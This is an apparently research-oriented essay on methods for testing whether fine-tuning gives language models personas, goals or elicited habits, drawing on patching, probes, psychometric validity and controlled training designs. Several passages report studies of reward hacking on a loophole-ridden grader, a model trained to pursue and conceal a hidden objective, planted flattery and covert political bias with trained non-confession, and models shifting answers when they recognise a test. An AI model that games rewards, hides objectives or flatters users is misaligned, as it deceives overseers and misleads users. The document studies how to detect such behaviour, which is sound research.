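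To see where the habits are stored, the researchers used patching. They replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of the model before fine-tuning, either at the system prompt or at the markers that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. Patching the system prompt removed more of the behaviour when the habit was narrow, and patching the assistant markers removed more when it was broad. In the model that had learned to cheat on tests under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the markers at layer 16 reduced cheating from 72% to 46%.

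The result for narrow habits nearly follows from the definition of "narrow", because a habit that appears under only one prompt must depend on that prompt. The result for broad habits is more informative because it identifies a place that all conversations share. But it doesn't show that the activations there represent a character rather than a set of habits that apply whenever the assistant speaks.

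Zhao and colleagues also used their model to limit cheating when training Qwen3-4B on programming problems by reinforcement learning. They added a KL penalty for changes in its behaviour under the default prompt. The grader had a loophole, and without the penalty Qwen3-4B exploited it in 50% of answers under the training prompt and 54% under a prompt that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and most of the gain in accuracy remained. An ordinary KL penalty under the training prompt also stopped the cheating, but it eliminated most of the accuracy gain. The reward came from a program that ran tests, so we don't yet know whether this works for human preferences.

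### A goal inside a grid world

Researchers have made less progress in finding goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a finished assistant from OpenAI, as it moved through small mazes. The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time. Its goal of reaching a particular square came from the prompt, not from training.

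They first tested the model's behaviour and found that it chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids, 7 squares wide, and 79% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, doesn't change its difficulty, and none of these changes had a significant effect. This counts against the idea that the model had merely learned to favour certain directions.

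The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model collected it 67% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games. If so, this would be a small example of an aim from training competing with an aim from the prompt. But their prompt also explained that keys open doors and said the agent must pick up the key first. Replacing the key with a symbol that the prompt doesn't explain would show how much of the model's attraction to the key came from the instructions.

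Next they looked for the maze inside the network by training a probe to predict, from the model's activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small neural-network probe got about 70% of squares right. On grids where it reached 76%, a linear probe reached only 39%. The decoded maps were blurry, but on average they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

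An imprecise map could explain some of the model's mistakes, because an agent may head straight for the goal's location on its map even when that location is wrong. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, with the share ranging from 37% in the densest mazes to 88% in fairly open ones.

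That figure should be compared with the roughly 50% that random moves would score, since two of the four possible moves on an open grid usually bring the agent closer to the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded map (87% against 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes). We would expect the opposite if the model used the decoded map to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to reducing a blurry map to a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the moves fitted the decoded map better than the real maze. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct, so the fit would have risen even if the model did not use the map.

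They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. From activations recorded just after the model's written reasoning, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% from activations before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. From the activations before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But random guessing is easy to beat, because a decoder that detected only the rough direction of the goal could often be right by repeating a move or two.

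The researchers used patching to test whether any of this affects what the model does. They made pairs of 7-by-7 mazes in which moving the agent or the goal changed the best move, and copied activations from the model's run on one maze into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always did. But replacing every layer at the squares of the maze amounts to showing the model a different maze, so this result is little evidence of where a goal or plan is stored.

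GPT-OSS-20B's activations therefore contain information about the goal's position. Nobody has yet shown that the model navigates using the map that the probe decodes. Arghal and colleagues tried only three layers, one at a time, and the information may be spread over many. A study of goals learned in training would face the same difficulty and would also have to find a goal that no prompt mentions.

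### A direction for almost any label

Subtracting one group's average activations from another's gives a direction even if researchers split the answers into groups at random, so finding a direction doesn't show that its label is correct. Similarly, with 4,096 activations per token, a linear probe can usually divide 4,000 examples into any two groups without error. Only its accuracy on new examples counts as evidence, and even then researchers need control tasks to show what the probe has learned.

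Steering rules out meaningless directions but doesn't show whether the remaining ones are labeled correctly. Prompts that ask for an evil character may also make answers shorter and more theatrical, and the "evil" vector will include those differences. Researchers can check a label by removing the most obvious cue. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) did this for emotions, because earlier probes had learned from texts containing words like "devastated" and might have detected only the words. Keeman wrote 96 scenes without emotion words, such as a table set for two with a photograph and an urn at one place.

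In three base models and their assistant versions, probes still distinguished these scenes from neutral ones perfectly, but they were slightly worse at identifying the emotion. Patching then showed that activations from a text about one emotion helped the model classify a scene about another. The activations therefore carried a signal that something emotional was happening, and labeling them with a particular emotion would have been too specific. Patching could also test whether the label on a persona vector is too specific. An "evil" vector, for example, might carry only the information that the speaker is a fictional character.

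Labels for goals are harder to check, because researchers first need examples of systems that have goals. Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's activations. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the examples came from models trained with sparse or dense loss functions, which give rare or frequent feedback, and Xu and Rivera treated sparse feedback as the mark of a goal-directed system. Rajcic and Søgaard see some advantage in not having to calculate the best possible behaviour. But the approach relies on the classifier generalising correctly from a sample of supposedly goal-directed systems.

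The objection about how finely to specify a goal applies to probes too. Researchers could answer it in much the same way, by checking whether the activations differ when two versions of a goal call for different actions. The choice of training examples is a more serious problem. The CoinRun agent also received feedback rarely, only when it reached the coin, and it learned to run past coins. A classifier that labelled the agent goal-directed might be right, but it wouldn't identify the goal.

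### What shared representations can show

Much of the internal evidence for personas comes from directions or features that change during fine-tuning and also respond to characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues point out that this evidence may be biased. Representations that a model has kept from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones it learned later, in which case researchers will mostly find the kept ones.

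The methods can add to this bias. The autoencoder in the study of GPT-4o learned its dictionary from pretraining text, so it was unlikely to contain a feature that first appeared in later training. Vetter and colleagues say that their comparison can detect only changes in existing features. Autoencoders trained on base models generally work well on the assistants built from them, but a small new mechanism would hardly affect that overall performance, even if it mattered a great deal in a few situations.

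Even without this bias, shared representations would not favour the persona account over the elicitation account. If the base model can already represent a helpful consultant, training could be described as selecting that character or as making an existing way of answering more accessible. As with behaviour, evidence for a persona would require several related traits to change together as predicted, here in the features that represent them. The goal account is also compatible with shared representations, because a mechanism for winning approval could use everything the base model knows about people.

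A mechanism that the base model lacks would be evidence for the goal account. Researchers could look for one with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for two models, which can include features that only one of them has. They could train it on versions of a model from just before and just after preference fine-tuning, then look for new features that track what would please the user. If removing such a feature stopped the assistant from seeking approval across many subjects but left intact its ability to predict what users like, the goal account would have the causal link that the grid-world study lacks.

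## Checking that a measure captures what it names

Suppose researchers find a feature that they call "approval-seeking", and an assistant flatters users less once they remove it. They may have removed a goal, a habit of praising, or only a tendency to use warm phrasing. Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the 1950s, when they had many tests for traits such as anxiety but no agreed way to check whether a test measured the trait it was named after.

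### Construct validity

Researchers can check a multiple-choice spelling test by giving the same pupils a dictation, but an anxiety test needs a different kind of check because no single observation settles how anxious somebody is. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that researchers write down how the trait should relate to other traits and to things people can observe, then test those relations. Suppose students with higher test scores have sweatier palms when they hear that they failed an exam. The test may measure anxiety, but it may also measure academic ambition. If scores also rise with friends' ratings of tenseness and are unrelated to career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. A test has construct validity to the extent that such predictions hold.

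The method works only if researchers mean the same thing by the trait. If one researcher counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes suppressed hostility, evidence that a test measures aggressiveness in the second sense may be evidence against its measuring aggressiveness in the first. "Persona" has this problem because Mukherjee and colleagues count a single trait as a persona, which it isn't under stricter definitions.

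When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl see three possibilities: the test doesn't measure the trait, the theory about the trait is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. A researcher who then changes the theory needs fresh data to test the new version, just as they would to test an assumption added to rescue a theory.

Consistent scores are not enough to show that a questionnaire measures the traits it names. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 finished models 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, all with an internal consistency of at least 0.93 out of 1. Then 151 people rated the models' replies to ordinary requests. On average, the questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.09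 with these ratings. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, though with 25 models even that could be chance.

### Several traits, several methods

Every score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, mention old ratings of teachers in which intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, presumably because raters who liked a teacher marked everything up. To detect such effects, they recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulating all the correlations. They look for four things:

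1. Two methods of measuring one trait agree to a useful degree.
2. They agree more than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They agree more than measures of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

Two measures of persona should therefore agree with each other more than either agrees with a measure of goal-directedness, even if one judge model produced both a persona score and a goal score. The third requirement is the hardest to meet. In data from the 1930s that Campbell and Fiske reprint, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

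In an invented example, researchers have 60 versions of an assistant and want to know how caring each one's persona is and how strongly it seeks approval. A judge model scores both traits from conversations. A program scores them from the assistant's choices, measuring caring by how often it gives up points in a game to help a stranger, and approval-seeking by how often it picks the reply that a user would like better. The researchers also record the average length of each version's replies.

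| Invented correlations | Persona (judge) | Approval (judge) | Persona (choices) | Approval (choices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (judge) | 0.75 | | | |
| Persona (choices) | 0.15 | 0.12 | | |
| Approval (choices) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | |
| Reply length | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two persona measures hardly agree (0.15), while the judge's persona score closely follows the judge's approval score (0.75). The bottom row suggests why. Among versions with equally long replies, the correlation between the judge's two scores would be

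(0.75 − 0.85 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.80²)) = 0.07 / 0.32 = 0.22

The "persona" score mostly measures the judge's bias toward long replies. If the researchers had used only the judge, they might have reported that caring assistants seek approval. The table doesn't show that the game is a valid measure of caring, though, and it may be a poor one too. Human ratings would give the researchers a third method.

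Real judges can have a similar problem. Contreras had three judge models rate the replies, and their verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The replies were also rated on "responsiveness", which is roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. The rated models' questionnaire answers on this trait correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after adjusting for length and formatting, and no judge had rated a model from its own developer.

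A bias that judges share with the models they grade would produce this pattern, and adding more judges wouldn't reveal it, because they would all agree. However, the evidence is thin, because the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is based on 25 models and one significance test (p = 0.04) with no correction for the other comparisons.

The methods also need to differ substantially. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix for language models in which the methods are direct questions, paraphrases, other languages and assigned personas. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods, so they would probably consider agreement between a question and its paraphrase closer to reliability than to validity. Less similar methods can disagree badly. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic ways of building psychological profiles of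 users and found that scores for the same trait correlated at 0.06 on average.

### Models with a known goal or character

To check that a test would detect a goal or character if a model had one, researchers need a positive control, which is a model they have trained to have a known goal or character.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. They used synthetic documents to teach the model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model went on to exploit other errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, as we would expect if it had acquired the goal of pleasing reward models and not just a few separate habits. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model,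 and three found it.

One model and four teams can't provide a reliable detection rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant, and replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could repeat each audit 16 times. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and the other half through supervised fine-tuning on documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either more supervised fine-tuning or KTO, a method that learns from answers marked good or bad. Every model showed its planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did, so the controls did have the behaviours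 the audits were meant to find.

The investigator could submit ten guesses per audit. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% using the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue outside the chat format. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then trained with supervised fine-tuning not to confess, but 22.2% for those trained on conversations and then with KTO.

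When audits detect a behaviour only 22% of the time, finding nothing is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. Somebody who thought an assistant equally likely to have the behaviour or not should still put the chance that it does at 44% after an audit finds nothing, even if audits never raised false alarms. But audits can raise them, because models sometimes admit to things they don't do. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, which is partly why steering lowered the investigator's success to 22.3%. Running the same audits on the unmodified Llama would show how often ten guesses include something like flattery when nobody has planted it.

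Planted behaviours are imperfect stand-ins for real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find. A model that flatters every user may also have a habit rather than a goal. A positive control for goals therefore needs evidence like that of Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, whose model did unrewarded things that served the same end.

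An easier positive control is to assign the trait in a prompt. *MindShift* (2025) did this before giving models the MMPI, a clinical personality questionnaire. The scores of large instruction-tuned models moved in the expected direction 95% to 100% of the time, and the paper concludes that the questionnaire is valid for language models. The result shows that the questionnaire can register a trait, but a model told to be paranoid can produce the expected score just by predicting how a paranoid person would fill in the form. To learn what a model's score means when no prompt assigns a trait, researchers would also have to check that assigning a trait left scores on unrelated scales unchanged and that the score predicted behaviour outside the questionnaire.

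### Random labels, random weights and neutral training

A negative control is a case where the measure should find nothing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

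- a linear probe: 97.2% − 71.2% = 26.0 points
- a small neural network: 97.3% − 92.8% = 4.5 points

The network's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in an accessible form. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that there is no reason to penalise memorisation, and that a more complex probe can give a truer picture of what the activations contain. That is fair if the question is what information is present. But when a probe is meant to detect a goal or a persona, it still helps to know how accurate it could be if there were none to detect. Researchers could give each of 50 system prompts a random label and see how well a probe learns the labels. If it did nearly as well as a probe trained to tell "caring" from "cold", the second probe might also just be recognising the prompts.

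Random weights provide a different control. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in them. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in neural networks. Probes on BERT, another early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. The comparison then changes to 100 copies of BERT with random weights, using

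p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (100 + 1)

If ten copies matched the trained model, p would be 11/101, or about 0.11, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for ruling out chance. No layer of the trained model passed this test. The words already contain some information about sentiment, and it remains after passing through random layers.

Features from sparse autoencoders need the same check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar interpretability scores for features from both types of transformer. A sensible-looking label is therefore weak evidence that training produced what the label describes.

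The natural baseline for claims about preference fine-tuning is the model just before that stage. A network with random weights can't serve as a control for behaviour because it writes gibberish. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from OLMo 3 7B after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and these vectors could already steer the finished assistant. So a persona vector that steers an assistant well isn't evidence that preference fine-tuning created the trait.

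Researchers also need a copy of the model given an equal amount of neutral training, because any training can change a score, as it did in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. For preference fine-tuning, they could use the same pairs of answers and choose each winner by tossing a coin. The copy would see the same text and get the same number of updates, but would learn nothing about what people prefer.

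### The neutrality gap

A good measure should change when, and only when, the trait it names changes. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test both conditions together in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They assign personas in prompts and do no training, so their results concern how already trained models respond to a persona description.

In one pair of questions, the prompt describes a user who likes either variable or stable sales. The target choice is between two sales regions with the same expected sales, one variable and one stable. The unrelated choice is between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. The prompt may leave colour out, state a colour preference, or say that the user has no consistent leaning. With two options, the researchers measure sensitivity as the change in one option's probability when the user's sales preference flips. If the model picks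 tangerine 70% of the time for the user who likes variable sales and 40% for the user who likes stable sales, sensitivity is 0.30. The researchers count anything above 0.15 as a shift.

Across 477 test cases and five open models, the unrelated choice shifted in at most 3.6% of cases when the prompt stated a preference for it. When the prompt stated that the user had no preference, it shifted in 37.7% to 76.3% of cases, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. A user with no colour preference may still pick one colour more often than the other, but how often they pick it shouldn't depend on their attitude to risk.

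Stable colour choices under a stated preference do not by themselves show that a model keeps risk and colour apart, because a model told that the user loves muted colours can pick pewter every time. A model that ignored the risk description would also give stable colour choices, which is why the design includes the target choice. Ren and colleagues partly reproduced this failure by blocking some of the attention through which the models read the risk description when comparing the options. This reduced the average shift in unrelated choices from 0.328 to 0.096, but it also reduced the effect on the target choices to 52% of its original size.

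Asking the models about the user's preference didn't expose the problem. In 515 of 800 evaluations, a model reported the user's neutrality with at least 90% accuracy and still shifted its choices. The shifts could also distort an experiment. When a risky fund had a vivid brochure and a safe fund a muted one, switching from a cautious to a risk-taking user raised the probability of choosing the risky fund by 95 percentage points. Swapping the brochure colours reduced that increase to 69.5 points.

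A supporter of the persona account might count some of these shifts as support, because a persona is supposed to bring related traits with it, and people who take risks may also like bright colours. That explanation is reasonable when the prompt doesn't mention colour, and Ren and colleagues don't count those shifts as failures. It doesn't justify shifts when the prompt describes the user as neutral.

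After fine-tuning, there is no prompt specifying which traits should stay fixed, so researchers have to list them in advance. If training on unsafe medical advice changes a model's honesty, the model could have a new persona. But the score may be measuring general disruption if the model's taste in phone cases changes just as much.

### Wording, recognised tests and low ability

A model that always picks the first of two options looks indifferent if researchers pool the results from both orders, because each option wins half the time. When the results are separated by order, this model chooses a given option every time in one order and never in the other, while an indifferent model chooses it about half the time in both.

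Wording can matter as much. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites earlier work in which an anxiety questionnaire, tested with alternative wordings and shuffled answers, was acceptably reliable for only six of 12 models. Contreras asked about the same tendencies directly and through short scenarios, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats this kind of instability as a sign that a test is measuring statistical artefacts.

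*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Tests designed for people fit language models badly, but an analysis of values in models' free-form text largely reproduced the structure that psychologists expect. So the problem may be the questionnaire format rather than an absence of values.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) built such checks into the experiment in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. Models chose which of six potions to learn to brew, and the researchers recorded where each model's favourite appeared in the list. They reran the game with acrobatic moves in place of potions, and again with invented words. Their main finding, that models choose goals differently from people, held in both versions.

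A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its answers. Contreras cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models' personality answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models saw more questions, with larger shifts in more capable models. Researchers can detect this by comparing early answers with late ones, or questionnaire answers with behaviour in ordinary work. Contreras put each question in a fresh conversation, which removes one clue, but a request to rate a statement from 1 to 5 still looks like a questionnaire. To check whether a measure still works when a model is hiding something, researchers could use the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained not to confess.

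Low ability can look like the absence of a goal. Everitt and colleagues deal with this by measuring ability first. Molinaro and colleagues ended their game with a surprise test in which the models had to brew every potion. A model that had brewed only one easy potion would have a perfect record until the test and then fail most of it. If a model could brew a potion it had rarely chosen, its choices weren't due to a lack of skill. If it couldn't, the researchers wouldn't know whether it had been unable to learn the recipe or had never tried.

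Moskvoretskii and colleagues had the same problem with the earliest checkpoints of OLMo 3, which couldn't write coherently enough to extract a persona vector from their output. They treat the result for those checkpoints as undefined, because the representation may have existed before the model could express it. Tests of goals should also treat the result as undefined when a model lacks the ability that the goal requires.

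## Writing predictions that can separate the accounts

A measure that passes all these checks still can't test an account until researchers write down which readings the account allows. They should do this before they train anything. The invented experiment below shows how, using the example of finding out what changes when preference fine-tuning rewards answers that save the user money.

### Fixing the experiment

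The researchers take an open base model, give it ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and then train it with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers about shopping and travel. The preferred answer in each pair saves the user more money, but the two are otherwise similar in length and quality. As a control, the researchers train another copy of the model on the same pairs, but choose the preferred answers at random. They publish the data, training settings, test questions and judge's instructions before the first run.

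In every training pair, the cheaper option also costs less in the long run. A model can therefore fit the data equally well by favouring low prices or low long-run costs, much as the CoinRun agent could earn its reward by seeking the coin or the end of the level. If some pairs had included a cheap printer with expensive ink, training would have taught the model the answer to a later test.

A supporter of each account then writes a prediction for each test, or "none" if the account doesn't imply one. All the figures are invented, and the starting rates are those of the coin-toss copy.

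| Test | Elicitation account | Persona account | Goal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt: how often the prompted base model saves the user money on new shopping questions | At most 5 points below the trained model | None | None |
| Thrifty habits: how often answers suggest mending things or using up leftovers when no money is at stake | None | Rises from 5% to at least 10% | None |
| Running costs: how often the model recommends a product that is dearer to buy but cheaper over time | None | None | Rises from 50% to at least 70% |
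| Employer pays: how often the model recommends the cheaper of two hotels when the user's employer pays | None | Rises from 50% to at least 60% | Stays near 50% |

The researchers need to set a limit on what counts as "short". They might allow 200 prompts of up to 50 tokens, pick the one that does best on practice questions, and test it once on new questions.

The test of thrifty habits leaves out money because a model that recommends cheap things on every subject may have gained only one trait. A supporter of the persona account has to list the habits that don't involve money beforehand, perhaps by having the base model write stories about thrifty people. They could also predict how often the trained model will save users money in a new domain, using the regular relationship that Mukherjee and colleagues found between persona rates inside and outside the training domain.

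Suppose one printer costs $40 and uses $90 of ink a year, while another costs $120 and uses $20 of ink a year. Over three years, the first costs $310 in total and the second costs $180. A model that has learned to favour low prices will recommend the $40 printer more often than before. A model that aims to save the user money will change its means and recommend the $120 printer, even if the user never mentions saving.

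Each prediction also needs a result that would count against it. For thrifty habits, this could be a 95% confidence interval entirely below 10%. An interval from 4% to 12% would be inconclusive, and the supporters should agree on that beforehand too.

Finally, the researchers list the auxiliary assumptions that anyone may use to excuse a failed prediction, each with its own check:

- The training worked. The trained model saves users money at least 20 points more often than the coin-toss copy on new shopping questions.
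- The model can do the sums. When asked directly which printer costs less over three years, it is right at least 90% of the time.
- The test of habits is sensitive. A system prompt that assigns a thrifty character raises the rate well above 10%.
- The judge model agrees with human raters on at least 90% of a sample of answers.

If a check fails, the tests that depend on it don't count for or against any account. Supporters of every account sign the document. A supporter who later thinks of another reason to discount a result can still propose it, but as a new hypothesis that needs a new experiment.

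### Possible outcomes

The tests of the short prompt, thrifty habits and running costs each check a prediction that only one of the accounts makes, so more than one account can pass.

| Short prompt is enough | Other thrifty habits appear | Model changes its means | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Elicitation only: a preference for low prices that a prompt can also bring out |
| No | Yes | No | Persona only: a thrifty character who overlooks running costs |
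| No | No | Yes | Goal only: an aim of saving money, without the character |
| Yes | Yes | No | Elicitation and persona: a thrifty character that the base model could already play |
| Yes | No | Yes | Elicitation and goal: an aim that draws on abilities a prompt can reach |
| No | Yes | Yes | Persona and goal: a thrifty character with an aim, which no short prompt reproduces |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
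| No | No | No | None: a habit of favouring low prices that training had to teach |

Only three of the eight outcomes favour a single account. All three accounts can pass together, because the base model may already be able to play a thrifty person, a short prompt may bring that person out, and thrifty people want to save money. The accounts partly answer different questions, about where a behaviour comes from, what else comes with it and what it is for. A good experiment will therefore often give a profile of passes and failures across the accounts instead of singling one out.

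To choose between two accounts, we need a test where they predict different results, such as one where the user's employer pays for a hotel. A model with a thrifty persona should still dislike an extravagant hotel, but a model with the goal of saving the user's money has no reason to prefer a cheaper room. Someone who defends the goal account and thinks the goal is to save anybody's money has to say so before the test.

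### How many answers a test needs

The persona account predicts a rise in thrifty habits from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual two-sided 5% significance level, the researchers need this many independent answers from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10, n is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 answers per model. Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 72 answers per model, and detecting a rise to 6% would take about 8,100.

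The elicitation account predicts a small difference, so the researchers need to show that the prompted base model is at most 5 percentage points worse. Failing to find a difference is not enough. If both models really save users money about 70% of the time, showing this takes about 1,040 answers from each.

### From predicted rates to a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio states how much more probable a result was under one account than under another. Suppose the persona supporter predicts thrifty habits in 10% of answers, and a rival predicts that the rate will stay at 5%. If k of n independent answers show such habits, the ratio is

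LR = (0.10 / 0.05)^k × (0.90 / 0.95)^(n − k)

With 10 thrifty answers in 100, the ratio is 7.9 in favour of the persona account. With 5 in 100 it is 0.19, which favours the rival by about 5 to 1. With 7 it is 0.84, which is almost no evidence either way. Someone who initially thought the persona account half as likely as its rival should think it about four times as likely after seeing 10 in 100.

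The ratio compares only the accounts that go into it. If 30 answers in 100 showed thrifty habits, the ratio would favour the persona account by more than 20 million to 1, even though that account's prediction of 10% would have been badly wrong. Researchers should also check whether the result was reasonably probable under the favoured account.

If two accounts predict the same result, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result can't separate them. For example, Keeman described the finding that base models already encode emotion as "precisely PSM's prediction", but the elicitation account predicts it too.

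### Why one training run is not enough

The 430 answers have to be independent, and answers from a single training run are not independent evidence about what the training does. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the same data, changing only the random seed. The data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. When the researchers later added the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" and asked for the model's name, some copies never answered "Hitler" and others did so up to 90% of the time. They sampled 1,000 answers per copy, enough to measure one copy's rate to within about 3 percentage points, but someone who had trained only one copy could not have known how typical its rate was.

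If N answers come from several runs with m answers each, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers, where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between runs. Suppose ρ is 0.1. Then 430 answers from five runs, 86 from each, are worth only about 45. More sampling hardly helps, because five runs can never be worth more than 5/0.1 = 50 independent answers. To reach 430, the researchers would need 86 runs with nine answers each. Few teams can afford that for a large model, so it makes sense to look for bigger effects. The 72 independent answers needed to detect a rise to 20% could come from as few as eight runs, with many answers from each.

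With a single run, researchers can't estimate ρ. They can report what that model does, but they can't attribute it to the training data with much confidence.

### A prediction that failed

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) followed part of this procedure. Terry used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of the assistant Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name favourite sports teams from the American South, and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. This prediction follows the reasoning of the persona account, since a fan of Southern teams is more likely than a fan of coastal teams to hold conservative views. Terry pre-registered nine questions on subjects such as abortion, immigration and gun rights.

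Both copies changed their answers, but in similar ways and without a clear political direction. Terry reported that the hypothesis had failed, and suggested that the copies might simply have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent.

Either suggestion could explain the failed prediction without abandoning the persona account, and both are easy to test. Training a third copy to name favourite colours would show what expressing opinions does on its own. The failed prediction is also weak evidence, because Terry trained one copy on each dataset, with fewer than 100 examples, and didn't first check how strongly the original model associates these teams with politics. If that association is very weak, the persona account predicts almost no difference.

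### Inoculation prompting

A good way to test the persona account is to keep the training answers the same but change what they imply about the speaker. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving it out when the model is in use.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without that prompt, the model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions than a model trained without it. A placebo prompt that mentioned writing code, but no flaw in it, didn't have this effect.

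*The persona selection model* explains the effect with the analogy of a child who plays a bully in a school play. Praising the performance teaches the child to act rather than to bully. This explanation fits the results, but Marks and colleagues published it afterwards. The elicitation account, as people usually state it, doesn't predict whether a training prompt will matter, and the goal account can't predict this until someone names a goal.

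Other explanations don't depend on what the answers imply about a character. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so that training has less reason to change the model in general. Another possibility is that the model ties everything it learns to the exact wording of the training prompt. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Irrelevant training prompt | Many rewordings of the inoculation prompt | Trait supplied by extra weights, without any text |
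|---|---|---|---|
| The request changes what the answers imply about the Assistant | No protection | Protection | No protection |
| The trait is already present, so training adds less of it | No protection | Protection | Protection |
| The model ties what it learns to the prompt's wording | Protection | Less protection | No clear prediction |

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) tests the irrelevant prompts and the rewordings in seven supervised fine-tuning experiments. Irrelevant statements, such as one about honey never spoiling, sometimes gave significant protection, and rewording the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways often removed much of its effect. Part of the results can therefore be explained by the trained behavior becoming tied to the prompt's wording, though each data point came from a single run.

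In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights to produce an unwanted trait. They froze these weights, kept them attached during supervised fine-tuning on the main data, and then removed them. No text told the model that anyone had requested the behaviour, yet the method strongly suppressed the trait on average across nine experiments. The averages are uncertain, and some of the confidence intervals were calculated as if ten answers to the same question were independent.

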